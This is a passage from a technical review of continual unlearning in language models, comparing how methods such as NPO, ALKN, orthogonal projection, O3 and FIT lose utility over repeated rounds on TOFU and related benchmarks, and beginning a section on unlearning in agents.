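$$0.524 \times \left(\frac{0.482}{0.524}\right)^{5} \approx 0.35.$$

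The model ended at 0.184, having lost 65% of its utility instead of the predicted 34%. The developer would not have noticed the error after a second round, because the prediction was still almost exactly right at that point. The loss per round doubled in the third round and doubled again between the fourth and the fifth.

The losses grew even though the researchers halved the learning rate after every round, which made the training steps smaller. By the fifth round, the rate was one sixteenth of the original. The researchers lowered it because most ordinary methods over-unlearned by the second or third round when the rate stayed constant.

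Part of the final drop in utility reflects extra forgetting. An overlap of about 0.35 counts as sufficient on TOFU, because even a model never trained on an author will use some of the right words. The fifth round went below that level, which the researchers describe as over-unlearning. But the third round reached almost the same overlap as the first and reduced utility by nearly twice as large a share, so stronger forgetting does not explain the whole trend.

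The utility score may exaggerate the acceleration. It is a harmonic mean of several scores on retained material, so it falls steeply when any one of them becomes small. For example, if one of ten scores falls from 0.6 to 0.1 while the others stay at 0.6, the ordinary mean drops to 0.55 and the harmonic mean drops to 0.40. The near-total loss of one or two abilities could therefore account for much of the final drop.

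Other methods in the same experiment followed different paths.

| Method | Utility after round 1 | Predicted after round 5 | Observed after round 5 | Overlap in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain prediction loss | 0.477 | 0.327 | 0.081 | 0.103 |
| Gradient ascent with retain KL loss | 0.396 | 0.129 | 0.206 | 0.311 |
| NPO alone | 0.484 | 0.352 | 0.382 | 0.403 |
| NPO with retain prediction loss | 0.482 | 0.347 | 0.184 | 0.323 |
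| NPO with retain KL loss | 0.473 | 0.314 | 0.279 | 0.365 |
| Task-vector subtraction | 0.483 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.303 |

Projecting from the first round would have underestimated the later loss of utility for four of the six methods and overestimated it for the other two. Gradient ascent with the KL loss lost a quarter of its utility in the first round and proportionally less in most later ones. NPO without a retain loss seems to have preserved utility best, but the model had barely forgotten the first four authors, with an overlap of 0.843. The two versions of NPO with a retain loss scored almost the same after one round but differed widely after five, which a ranking based on a single round would have missed.

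A method can also preserve utility late in a sequence because it has stopped removing knowledge. Gao and colleagues ran ten unlearning requests on TOFU, each covering two authors. With one of the random-answer methods, which used refusals as its replacement answers on TOFU, accuracy on the remaining authors fell from 81.5% after the first request to 70.2% after the tenth, but hardly changed over the last three. Over the ten requests, accuracy on test questions about the unlearned authors rose from 25.7% to 63.5%, so the safety gain was shrinking as utility levelled off.

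The decline can be steeper when the material is more closely related. When Wuerkaixi and colleagues removed three Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B, one book per round, both versions of NPO with a retain loss left the model with scores of zero on related material about the books and on a broad set of sentences the researchers had generated from the model. With some other ordinary methods, the model kept more than half of its original score on both tests but forgot less of the books.

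### Accumulative decline and cascading degradation

Wuerkaixi and colleagues attribute the falling utility to accumulative decline and cascading degradation. Cascading degradation occurs because the portions resemble one another. All the author profiles in TOFU have the same question-and-answer form, so unlearning four authors also removes some of what the model learned about the next four. Applying the usual training to those next four then easily leads to over-unlearning, because the model has already partly lost the answers.

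A simple calculation separates the two. Let $U_t$ be utility after round $t$, and let $D_t = U_{t-1} - U_t$ be the loss in that round. Let $I_t$ be the loss from removing the same portion from the original model, to the same level of forgetting. The total loss after $T$ rounds is then

$$U_0 - U_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (D_t - I_t).$$

The first sum is the accumulative decline. The second is the extra loss due to each round's position in the sequence, including any cascading degradation.

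The researchers tested both parts of their explanation on TOFU, using NPO with a retain loss. They first measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answers in each portion, before any unlearning and again just before that portion's turn. The probabilities had fallen substantially by then, so the model had partly forgotten later portions in advance. They then removed each portion separately from the original model, adjusting the learning rates until word overlap with the forgotten answers was similar in both settings. A round in the sequence reduced utility more than removing the same portion independently ($D_t > I_t$), and the gap widened in later rounds. If each round had removed a constant share of the current utility, $D_t$ would have been smaller than $I_t$, because a damaged model has less utility to lose.

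This comparison is good evidence that later rounds reduce performance more at a similar level of measured forgetting, but weaker evidence that earlier partial forgetting is the reason. By the fifth round, the sequential model differs from the original in many ways. For example, its general abilities are already damaged and may degrade more easily under any further training. A better test would first damage a model to the same extent with unrelated material and then remove the portion in question.

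One experiment alternated between unlearning news articles and unlearning Harry Potter books for seven rounds. Moving from news to Harry Potter in the second round lowered utility only slightly, and by less than removing two Harry Potter books in succession. The ordinary methods deteriorated significantly when the third round returned to news. This fits the idea that related portions of the removed text interfere with each other. However, the model was already more damaged going into the third round than into the second, so general fragility could also explain the result.

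### Why partly forgotten answers produce larger updates

The proposed mechanism depends on the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each change to the weights. If the model gives an answer probability $\pi$, the gradient of the usual training loss is

$$\nabla(-\log \pi) = -\frac{\nabla \pi}{\pi}.$$

Gradient ascent uses the same quantity with the opposite sign. Wuerkaixi and colleagues point out that a small $\pi$ in the denominator may make the gradient large. This doesn't mean that the update grows without limit, because $\nabla \pi$ usually shrinks as well. In a logistic model, which turns a score $z$ into a probability $\pi = \sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the two effects combine into

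$$\nabla \log \pi = (1-\pi)\,\nabla z.$$

The factor $1-\pi$ is 0.02 for an answer that the model gives with 98% probability and 0.5 for one it gives with 50% probability, so the second answer gets a push 25 times as strong. As the probability approaches zero, the factor approaches its maximum of 1.

Suppose, for example, that each step of gradient ascent lowers an answer's score by exactly $1-\pi$. After ten steps, an answer that starts at 98% is still at about 98%, because its score has dropped only from 4 to 3.8. An answer that starts at 50% falls to about 0.02%, as its score drops from 0 to −8.6. A recipe that barely affects a memorized answer is therefore much too strong for one that earlier rounds have weakened.

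Proposition 2.1 in the same paper makes this argument precise for a logistic model that unlearns two datasets by gradient ascent. Example $i$ in the first dataset must have the same label as example $i$ in the second and resemble it more than it resembles the others. Removing the first dataset then lowers the scores on the second as well. The factor $1-\pi$ is therefore larger when the second round begins, and it stays larger at every step than it would have been from the original model. Over $T$ steps and $n$ examples, the differences add up to

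$$\lVert \Delta\theta_{\text{sequential}} \rVert_{X^\top X} > \lVert \Delta\theta_{\text{independent}} \rVert_{X^\top X} + TC\sqrt{n},$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights while the model unlearns the second dataset and $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the data. The result extends to longer sequences if at least one earlier dataset resembles the current one in this way.

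The proposition does not directly support the claim about utility. The norm in the formula equals the length of $X\Delta\theta$, the vector of changes in the scores on the second forget set, and it contains no term for retained abilities. The proof also assumes plain gradient ascent with no retain loss, and a model far simpler than a language model.

The most important assumption is that both scenarios use the same number of steps. A developer who stopped as soon as an answer had become unlikely enough would need fewer steps for a partly forgotten answer and could avoid the excess. This makes the experiment at equal forgetting harder to interpret, because the researchers adjusted the learning rates to equalize forgetting and still saw a larger loss. Word overlap may be too coarse a measure of forgetting. Yuan and colleagues found that a model that had never seen the forgotten authors still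 scored 0.41 on it. Once an unlearned model is near that level, the probability of the true answer can fall much further while the overlap hardly changes, so the sequential model may have been over-unlearned. An experiment that matched the answers' probabilities as well as their word overlap could show whether the extra loss disappears.

### Other reasons for growing losses

NPO should in principle resist this mechanism, because its push against an answer weakens as the answer becomes less likely than it was under a reference model. But Yuan and colleagues observed that each new round used the model left by the previous round as its reference, so answers that earlier rounds had already weakened got the full push again. When the researchers kept the original model as the reference throughout, NPO's utility stabilized over the ten 1% rounds. This is direct evidence that resetting the reference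 each round contributed to NPO's collapse. However, keeping the original model means retaining the personal data it contains, which they say violates the right to be forgotten.

A shrinking retain set is another cause. In the TOFU sequences, each removed author also leaves the retain set, so after nine rounds of 10%, only 20 of the 200 authors remain to protect other abilities. Yuan and colleagues tested this with their own method, which combines "I don't know" answers with an added retain loss. Its utility dropped to nearly zero at the end of the 10% sequence, mainly because it did worse on general knowledge. They avoided most of the late drop by adding unrelated examples to keep the retain set at 2,000 examples. Part of the decline in the long TOFU sequences may therefore come from the benchmark, since a real developer would usually have plenty of harmless text left.

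The retain set has to resemble the abilities at risk, though. Gao and colleagues cut it to 5% of its original size, about 250 examples. After unlearning the last school subject, they saw significant losses with all the ordinary methods they compared. Replacing 90% of the retained science questions with questions from CommonsenseQA also led to significant drops on science. An agent developer would face this problem with abilities that are hard to sample, such as recovering from an unexpected error.

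In *FIT to Forget*, Xu and colleagues propose three causes of collapse: overlapping requests, unstable updates from one round to the next, and gradual drift of the weights from their original values. Overlap explains how forgetting personal details could damage ordinary language. If a hundred requests all contain sentences such as "She was born in", each round lowers the probability of those common words along with the private fact that follows. Because these words recur across requests, their probability keeps falling until the model can't use them properly anywhere. This differs from cascading degradation because it damages language that no request was meant to remove.

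### Removing everything jointly

For each new request, a developer can return to the original model and remove all the portions of data requested so far together, which avoids updating a model already damaged by unlearning. Wuerkaixi and colleagues compared this joint approach with sequential unlearning, keeping word overlap on the forget set similar. As the number of portions grew, utility declined only mildly under joint unlearning but fell drastically under sequential unlearning.

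They consider joint unlearning unrealistic in practice, and in their setting the data from other requests are not available during a round. The objection is strong for privacy requests, because the developer would have to store both the original model and all the data that people had asked it to delete. Joint unlearning also takes more computation. If computation is proportional to the amount of data processed, 20 rounds require processing 210 portions of data instead of 20, and 100 rounds require 5,050 instead of 100.

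The objection is weaker for hazardous knowledge. Nobody has a legal right to make a developer delete its collection of virology papers, so the developer can keep the forget set and reuse it. It must store the original weights securely, because anyone who stole them would also get the hazardous knowledge.

One compromise is to group requests into fewer, larger rounds. The utility lost in a round seems to depend little on how much the round removes. In the single-round tests by Zare Zade and colleagues, the original model had a utility of about 76 out of 100. NPO with a retain prediction loss lowered it to 64 when removing 1% of the authors, and to 57 when removing either 5% or 10%. If each of ten 1% rounds took the same share of the remaining utility as the first, utility would end at about 14, compared with 57 for removing the same number of authors at once. When Yuan and colleagues ran repeated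 rounds with the same combination of losses, the outcome was worse than this estimate.

The results of Gao and colleagues support the same conclusion. They removed their four school subjects in four separate requests and also in two, pairing biology with physics and chemistry with economics. After two requests, the random-answer methods scored 75% to 76% on CommonsenseQA and 76% to 77% on OpenbookQA. These scores are two to four points below the 78% and 80% of Gao and colleagues' own method, which they describe as nearly lossless on these tests. After four requests, they reported losses of 20% and 30%. Unless other settings also differed between the two experiments, halving the number of rounds prevented most of the damage.

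If privacy requests had a 30-day deadline, a developer could batch them by month and run about twelve rounds of unlearning a year, regardless of the number of requests. Most of these experiments have tested fewer than twelve rounds.

### What the designs leave open

The ordinary methods in these sequences ran on models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The experiments don't show whether results would differ in larger models, which might forget one topic with less effect on others, or might store knowledge in a way that makes related topics harder to separate. Most sequences also stop after three to ten rounds, too few to show whether an accelerating loss continues or levels off before utility reaches zero. The 100-round sequence is long enough to show this, but only for gradient ascent.

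The removed material is mostly a stand-in for private or copyrighted text, and in TOFU the model learned it shortly before the experiment. Wuerkaixi and colleagues suggest that shallow memories make over-unlearning more likely, which partly explains their poor results on news. Hazardous knowledge from a model's main training is probably more deeply embedded, so removing it may require stronger unlearning in every round. Some experiments do look beyond privacy and copyright. Gao and colleagues divided 200 examples of unsafe replies into three unlearning requests, and the school-subject sequence at least removes whole areas of knowledge. The benchmark for *FIT to Forget* mixes harmful content with personal and copyrighted text.

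The comparisons between sequential and independent unlearning also lack a matched control. Five rounds of unlearning with a retain loss add five rounds of training on the retain set, which can itself narrow a model's abilities. Repeating the sequence with the portions in a different order would show whether later rounds reduce task performance more because they come later or because of the data they contain. In the school-subject experiment, biology came first with 1,192 examples and economics came last with 237.

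All these studies measure utility on questions or short pieces of text, so none of the scores covers an agent's ability to choose actions, keep track of what it has done or react to results. The scores also cannot be converted into an agent's performance, such as how often it would choose a wrong action. For example, a fall from 0.524 to 0.482 in a harmonic mean of word overlap and answer probabilities might come from less precise wording, which would hardly matter to an agent that clicks buttons, or from a weaker grasp of instructions, which could cause most long tasks to fail.

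## Methods designed for repeated unlearning

Some methods designed for long sequences of unlearning restrict how each round may change the weights, so that rounds interfere less with one another. These changes can still harm the model's other abilities. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and control the model's answers with added parts, such as a detector for questions about material the model is meant to forget, but the unwanted knowledge remains in the model.

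### Separate parameters and softer targets

ALKN (adaptive localization of knowledge negation) applies task-vector subtraction to the current model in each round. The developer trains a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts the copy's changes from the model with a step length of 0.8. Wuerkaixi and colleagues added three restrictions on how the copy learns the forget set.

Softer targets reduce training on answers that earlier rounds have already weakened. If the model gives a token probability $\pi$ before the round begins, the training target for that token is

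$$\tilde{y} = \sigma\big(10(\pi - 1)\big)$$

instead of 1. The loss is $-\tilde{y}\log\pi$, so the target works as a weight. A token with a probability of 98% gets a weight of 0.45, and one with 50% gets 0.007. In the logistic model discussed earlier, an answer at 50% got a push 25 times as strong as one at 98%. With these weights, its first push would be little more than a third as strong. This directly addresses cascading degradation.

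A mask steers each round towards different parameters. Every parameter has a score $m$, which the method updates during training:

$$m \leftarrow m + \lambda\, G_u \odot G_r - \mu M.$$

Here $G_u$ is the gradient of the training loss on the forget set, $G_r$ is the gradient of the prediction loss on the retain set, and $\odot$ multiplies them parameter by parameter. $M$ marks the parameters that earlier rounds used, which lowers their scores. Those parameters also get a lower learning rate. Training starts with all parameters active and ends with only the highest-scoring 30% active.

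Only a few rounds can use entirely separate parameters. If each round ends up using 30% of them, the fourth must reuse some. Storing $G_r$ also takes as much memory as another copy of the weights, although the researchers suggest storing only the signs of its largest entries.

In its developers' tests on TOFU, ALKN had a utility of 0.453 after five rounds, compared with 0.296 for plain task-vector subtraction, and it forgot slightly less. Its final utility fell to 0.335 without the soft targets, 0.377 without the lower learning rate, and 0.389 without the mask. These three versions also forgot more than the full method, so the drops overstate how much utility each part preserves at equal forgetting. On the Harry Potter books, ALKN kept 66% of the original score on related material after three rounds, while NPO with a retain loss kept none.

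### Projecting updates away from earlier rounds

In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) point out that changes to separate parameters can still have overlapping effects, because every input passes through the whole network. Their method, continual orthogonal projection (COP), instead keeps the model's responses to earlier forget sets fixed.

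A linear layer, a basic building block of a language model, multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. After each round, the developer runs the forget set through the model, records the inputs that reach each layer, and finds the directions that account for most of them. These directions become the columns of a matrix $V$. In later rounds, the developer replaces the layer's gradient $G$ with

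$$\tilde{G} = G\,(I - VV^\top).$$

The factor $I - VV^\top$ removes the part of an input that lies along the stored directions. If an input lies entirely along them, then $\tilde{G}x = 0$ and the update can't change the layer's output for that input. For example, if a layer takes two numbers as input and $V$ contains only the direction of the first, later updates can change only the second column of $W$.

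The projection applies to both the retain loss and the forget loss. Without it, training on the retain set could bring back forgotten answers, and further unlearning could weaken those answers beyond the level the developer had accepted. A developer can add COP to gradient ascent, NPO or any other gradient-based method, and doesn't need to keep the old forget sets.

Theorem 1 in the paper gives conditions under which the protection is exact. The developer must train only linear weights, never remove a direction from $V$, and make every update satisfy $\Delta W\,V = 0$. For a given example $z$, the inputs to every layer must lie within the stored directions after round $i$. The model's output then satisfies

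$$f_{\theta_k}(z) = f_{\theta_i}(z) \quad \text{for every later round } k,$$

no matter how large the later updates are. The proof follows $z$ through the network. The first layer gets the same input as before and responds to it in the same way, so the next layer also gets the same input, and so on up to the answer.

The theorem guarantees stable answers to forgotten questions, but a later round can still harm retained abilities through directions outside $V$. COP probably protects some retained material too, since the remaining TOFU profiles have the same form as the forgotten ones and so share directions with them. The experiments meet the theorem's conditions only approximately, because the researchers stored at most 256 new directions per layer in each round, their optimizer adjusted the updates after projection, and they trained some parameters that the projection does not cover.

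Each stored direction leaves fewer free for later rounds. Suppose a layer has 2,048 input directions and every round adds 256 to $V$. After five rounds, 768 remain free, and after eight, none remain and the layer can't change any further. Storing 16 directions per round would allow 128 rounds. However, when Belieni and colleagues varied the per-round limit on TOFU, utility rose with the number of directions stored. The settings that preserved the most utility over five rounds would therefore run out of free directions soonest.

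### How much utility COP saves

Belieni and colleagues ran five rounds of unlearning on TOFU with Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, removing two authors per round. They also used questions from RWKU to remove 20 real people, four per round, from the 3-billion-parameter model, which had learned about them during its main training. The table shows utility after the fifth round, first without COP and then with it. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't use a reference model.

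| Method | TOFU, 1B model | TOFU, 3B model | RWKU, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.599 | 0.667 | 0.497 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 → 0.461 | 0.224 → 0.566 | 0.366 → 0.485 |
| NPO | 0.496 → 0.532 | 0.456 → 0.571 | 0.603 → 0.605 |
| SimNPO | 0.463 → 0.517 | 0.554 → 0.600 | 0.620 → 0.720 |
| "I don't know" answers | 0.037 → 0.465 | 0.056 → 0.477 | 0.559 → 0.569 |

All four methods included a retain loss, which helps explain why some RWKU scores ended above the original. The two benchmarks use different utility scores, so scores can only be meaningfully compared within a column.

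COP improved final utility in all twelve comparisons, but some of the gain came with less forgetting. With gradient ascent on the 3-billion model, word overlap with the forgotten TOFU answers ended at 0.07 without COP and 0.38 with it. A model never trained on those answers scores roughly 0.4, so gradient ascent alone had over-unlearned. COP prevented most of this excess forgetting, which had little value.

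With NPO on the 1-billion model, the version with COP ended with higher utility and slightly lower overlap, both improvements. Some of this difference may come from tuning, because the researchers tuned the two versions separately. The versions already differed after the first round, when COP has nothing to protect and so can't affect the result. SimNPO on the same model gives a cleaner comparison. Its two versions had utilities of 0.537 and 0.535 after one round. After five rounds, utility was 0.463 without COP and 0.517 with it, at almost the same overlap.

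On RWKU, COP raised SimNPO's utility by 0.10. It left NPO's utility almost unchanged but let NPO forget more, reducing overlap from 0.12 to 0.04. Plain gradient ascent fell to a utility of 0.004 in the fourth round, then rose to 0.366 in the fifth. The researchers used a single random seed, so repeating the experiment could give considerably different results.

Utility still falls under COP, but more slowly. On the 1-billion-parameter model, utility under NPO with COP fell from 0.575 after the first TOFU round to 0.532 after the fifth, or about 2% per round. At that rate it would reach about 0.40 after 20 rounds, a third below the original. Tests of five rounds on models of at most 3 billion parameters can't show whether the rate would hold, especially as the room for new updates shrinks.

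### Filtering requests and choosing layers

Xu and colleagues designed FIT, the method in *FIT to Forget*, to handle hundreds of unlearning requests. It first filters out repeated content. The developer splits a new request into chunks and compares each chunk with earlier requests, using numerical representations of their meaning. If a chunk resembles something the model has already unlearned, the developer measures how much removing it changes the loss on the whole request, and skips the chunk only if the change is small. This check should keep a new person's name in the request even when the surrounding sentence resembles an earlier one.

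FIT then chooses an unlearning method by measuring how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the request's input representation. Requests with low sensitivity get aggressive training on random answers, those with medium sensitivity get NPO, and those with high sensitivity get NPO with a retain loss. Finally, the developer switches off each layer in turn to see how much the loss on the request changes, and updates only the quarter of layers that change it most.

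The filter requires the developer to keep a record of earlier requests, which is awkward when people have asked for that data to be deleted. It may also skip something that the model should forget. Choosing layers adds one evaluation per layer for every request.

Xu and colleagues measured utility by how closely the model's scores on the retain set matched those of a model trained only on that set, with 1 as a perfect match. On Llama-3-8B, FIT scored 0.88 after 60 requests and 0.71 after 120, then levelled off between 0.70 and 0.72 up to 300 requests. General ability also held up well, with MMLU accuracy at 65.6%, against 66.0% for the comparison model, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 57.0% against 58.8%.

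When the researchers used one fixed unlearning method instead of choosing one for each request, the model's MMLU score fell by less than four points to 62.4%, but its score on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps to solve, fell by three quarters to 14.1%. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the larger drop.

### Leaving the original weights unchanged

O3, the method that Gao and colleagues described as nearly lossless on their school-subject sequence, puts all unlearning into an adapter, a small set of extra weights. If a layer normally turns its input $h$ into $Wh$, the adapted layer produces

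$$h' = Wh + w(x)\,AB\,h.$$

The developer trains only the small matrices $A$ and $B$, which push the model towards refusals or random answers. A penalty on $\lVert A_{t-1}^\top A_t \rVert^2$ encourages each round to use different directions from the previous one. A separate detector compares the user's query $x$ with the material from each earlier round and sets $w(x)$ according to the closest match. Harmless queries should mostly bypass the adapter, so O3 needs no retain set.

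In a three-request sequence that O3's developers ran on TOFU, the method cut accuracy on the authors in the last request from 85.3% to 15.5%. Accuracy on the remaining authors fell from 85.8% to 84.9%. O3's adapter had 20 million trainable parameters, compared with 6.8 billion in the full model, and the method added 5.6% to the computation needed to answer queries.

False alarms can still add up over rounds. Suppose each round adds a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless queries, with independent errors. Together the detectors would flag 18% of harmless queries after 20 rounds and 63% after 100. Real detectors probably make overlapping errors, which would slow this growth. If the detectors miss a query about material meant to be forgotten, the original model answers it.

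In *CURaTE*, Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) use no adapter. They train a separate model to judge whether a prompt matches any stored forget request, and the system refuses to answer if it does. New requests take effect immediately, and the researchers report near-perfect preservation of other knowledge over any number of updates. This follows largely from the design, because the language model never changes and performance can drop only through mistaken refusals. Because the information remains in the weights, as Belieni and colleagues note, CURaTE is a filter rather than unlearning in the strict sense.

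Mistaken refusals could matter more for agents, which may call the model many times per task. If the filter checked every step and wrongly refused 1% of the time, it would interrupt about 40% of 50-step tasks, even though the model's knowledge is intact.

In *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also keep the original weights fixed, but control the model from inside. Their method, TFR-Net, multiplies individual outputs of a layer, called channels, by values between 0 and 1. In each round, it turns down channels that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, giving priority to those that have stood out over several rounds. It then partly restores channels it turned down in earlier rounds if they help with retained material and pose little risk of restoring forgotten answers.

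TFR-Net cancels a whole round if it raises the loss on the retain set by more than about 5%. This protects utility but leaves the removal request unfulfilled. TFR-Net measures the rise from the previous round, not from the original model, so 20 rounds that each raised the loss by 5% would multiply it by 2.7.

Wu and colleagues tested a sequence of 20 unlearning requests on LLaMA-7B. When the target was arithmetic, accuracy on the forget set fell to zero, and accuracy on retained material averaged 52% over the sequence. O3 averaged 63% on the retained material but at the end still correctly answered 60% of the questions it was meant to forget. On TOFU, TFR-Net preserved 99.85% of utility, but two measures of whether the model still revealed its training data improved by only 5.3% and 3.0%. An unchanged model would have preserved 100% of utility, so the high score mainly shows that TFR-Net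 did very little on TOFU.

### Why the results for ALKN disagree

Wuerkaixi and colleagues and Belieni and colleagues both ran five rounds of ALKN on TOFU, with completely different outcomes.

| Test | Original utility | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuerkaixi and colleagues, Phi-1.5, TOFU | 0.524 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.453 |
| Belieni and colleagues, 1B model, TOFU | 0.599 | 0.534 | 0.338 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
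| Belieni and colleagues, 3B model, TOFU | 0.667 | 0.436 | 0.084 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Belieni and colleagues, 3B model, RWKU | 0.497 | 0.070 | 0.089 | 0.134 | 0.156 |

Wuerkaixi and colleagues overstate their result. They report that utility fell by less than 0.06 over the five rounds, but it fell by 0.070, from 0.5237 to 0.4534. The smaller figure is correct only if the fall is measured from the end of the first round, when utility was 0.5128, which leaves out the first round's loss.

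They also say in their introduction that ALKN retains over 95% of utility after sufficient unlearning. Phi-1.5 had 98% of its original utility after one round, 93% after two and 87% after five. On Llama 2, the lowest utility during the TOFU sequence was 91% of the highest, and the Harry Potter results were lower still. None of their tabulated results for a full sequence supports the claim, though it might refer to the news articles, where they describe the loss as negligible. Even so, the 13% loss on Phi-1.5 over five rounds is much smaller than the near-total loss that Belieni and colleagues found.

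Wuerkaixi and colleagues' utility score also includes a test of completing general sentences, but this difference can't explain the gap, because a harmonic mean of 0.004 requires at least one ability to have almost disappeared. The 1-billion-parameter model had clearly broken down. It also predicted only 6% of the words in the forgotten answers correctly, even when it could see the correct preceding words, compared with 97% before unlearning.

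Model size is not a good explanation either. Phi-1.5 is close in size to the smaller Llama model, and the larger Llama model collapsed sooner. Belieni and colleagues also didn't require more forgetting, since they removed two authors per round instead of four. The Llama 3.2 models might still be unusually sensitive to ALKN for some other reason.

Tuning is a more plausible cause, because a team that tests a rival's method has less experience with it and less reason to make it work well. Belieni and colleagues did try twelve combinations of settings for ALKN, including the learning rate that Wuerkaixi and colleagues used and their practice of halving it after each round. But they picked the best combination on TOFU by the harmonic mean of utility and forget quality, a p-value that is often tiny, and this could have favoured a collapsed model. A model with a utility of 0.004 can score up to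 0.008 on this measure, while a model with a utility of 0.45 scores less than that if its p-value is below about 0.004. In the original ALKN experiment, the p-value was 0.00013 after the fourth round and 0.011 after the fifth.

This can't explain the failure on RWKU, where Belieni and colleagues chose settings by the harmonic mean of utility and the share of answer words the model no longer predicted. The chosen ALKN model scores about 0.25 on this measure, while the original model, with no unlearning, scores 0.40. All twelve combinations of settings therefore scored below the original model, which suggests that the search didn't include the settings ALKN needs or that the implementation differed from the original implementation.

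A sign in the published formula could have caused such a difference. ALKN's mask favours parameters where $G_u$ and $G_r$ have the same sign. Training the copy moves its weights along $-G_u$, so subtracting that change moves the real model along $+G_u$, which raises the loss on the retain set where the two gradients agree. Carrying the minus sign through the paper's derivation gives $-G_u \odot G_r$ instead of $+G_u \odot G_r$. If the original code has the correct sign, a team that followed the printed formula would have trained the parameters most likely to harm utility. The published results don't show whether this happened.

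Results from a third team make an inherent flaw in ALKN less likely. Xu and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, but ALKN did not collapse in their tests. On Llama-3-8B, its closeness to the comparison model on the retain set fell gradually from 0.80 after 60 requests to 0.62 after 300. MMLU accuracy ended at 62.2%, against 66.0% for the comparison model. On Qwen3-14B, closeness fell from 0.80 to 0.71. GSM8K accuracy fell further there, to 74.7% against 84.8%. The evidence suggests that ALKN can preserve much of a model's utility over many rounds, but may fail badly on a new model unless the developer finds suitable settings.

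### O3's opposite failures

Belieni and colleagues also tested O3, which preserved utility on TOFU but destroyed it on RWKU. Exact memorization is the share of words in an answer that the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding words.

| Test after five rounds | Utility | Word overlap on the forget set | Exact memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 1B model | 0.599 → 0.576 | 0.83 → 0.30 | 0.97 → 0.84 |
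| TOFU, 3B model | 0.667 → 0.639 | 0.93 → 0.34 | 0.99 → 0.91 |
| RWKU, 3B model | 0.497 → 0.062 | 0.72 → 0.03 | 0.66 → 0.45 |

On the 1-billion model, O3's final overlap on TOFU equals that of NPO with COP, which had an exact memorization of only 0.56. This makes O3 look successful, but a refusal at the start of an answer lowers overlap without removing the model's ability to continue the true answer once it has begun. O3's forgetting was also weak by both measures in earlier rounds, with an overlap of at least 0.50 after each of the first four.

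This conflicts with the strong forgetting that Gao and colleagues reported on TOFU. Request size does not explain the difference, because their first request also covered two authors, and accuracy on questions about those authors fell from 85.0% to 12.5%. They used a larger and older model, Llama 2 7B, and judged the answers it generated rather than its word-by-word predictions. Wu and colleagues also found that O3 left much of the target knowledge in place. Xu and colleagues scored forgetting by closeness to a model trained only on the retain set. After 300 requests, O3 scored 0.86 on Qwen3-14B but 0.64 on Llama-3-8B.

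Belieni and colleagues attribute the TOFU results to the detector, which probably missed many questions about the forgotten authors and so left the original model to answer them. On RWKU, the detector may instead have switched on the adapter too often, because questions about the 180 retained people closely resemble those about the 20 forgotten ones. Since the adapter produces refusals, this would ruin the answers about both groups. The researchers also kept the detector settings from TOFU. Counting how often the detector switched on the adapter for questions about retained people would test this explanation. If it is right, a developer would need to recalibrate the detector for each new kind of material using examples of harmless questions, which O3 was supposed to make unnecessary.

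## Unlearning experiments on agents

In 2026, several teams began to measure how unlearning affects language model agents. Their agents put away household objects, shop online, look up facts and control robots. The experiments show how much task performance an agent can lose after a single round of unlearning, and how much the measured loss depends on which tasks the researchers count and which model they use for comparison.

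### Forgetting one way of doing a task

Shi and Wang tested trajectory unlearning on ALFWorld with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter one. After this type of unlearning, the agent should still complete the target tasks, but in some other way. Both models had already received extra training on these benchmarks, because open models otherwise fail too many of the tasks.

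The ALFWorld experiments used 3,553 household tasks. In three experiments, the targets were every task of one type: 650 "Clean" tasks, in which the agent cleans an object and puts it somewhere, 459 "Heat" tasks, or 533 "Cool" tasks. In a fourth, "mixed" experiment, the targets were 100 tasks drawn at random from all six types. On WebShop, the targets were 100 of 1,000 shopping tasks. Each target task had at least one forget trajectory.

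These trajectories stand in for harmful ones. In the published example, the agent puts the same alarm clock on the same desk before and after unlearning, and the two routes differ only in a detour to an empty drawer. The researchers measured forgetting mainly by exact match, the share of attempts that repeat the forget trajectory action for action. The original agent repeated the Clean trajectories in only 33.9% of attempts because its choices vary between attempts.

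### How GiRPO works

Shi and Wang's method, group-injected relative policy optimization (GiRPO), extends a common form of trial-and-error training called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Under GRPO, an agent attempts the same task several times and earns a reward for each attempt. Training then makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely. GiRPO adds a way to steer the agent away from a chosen trajectory, which GRPO lacks.

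For each task, the agent makes $G$ real attempts, with rewards $r^1, \dots, r^G$. If the task is a target, GiRPO adds the forget trajectory to the group as if the agent had just produced it, and discards any real attempt that is identical to it. The forget trajectory gets a reward slightly below that of the worst real attempt:

$$r^f = \min_l r^l - \delta, \qquad \delta > 0.$$

GiRPO then computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the real rewards alone and converts every reward into an advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the training push:

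$$A^l = \frac{r^l - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad A^f = \max\!\left(\frac{r^f - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},\, -\lambda\right).$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ limits how strongly training pushes the agent away from the forget trajectory. Every action in a trajectory gets that trajectory's advantage. On the other tasks, a KL penalty also keeps the agent close to a frozen reference model.

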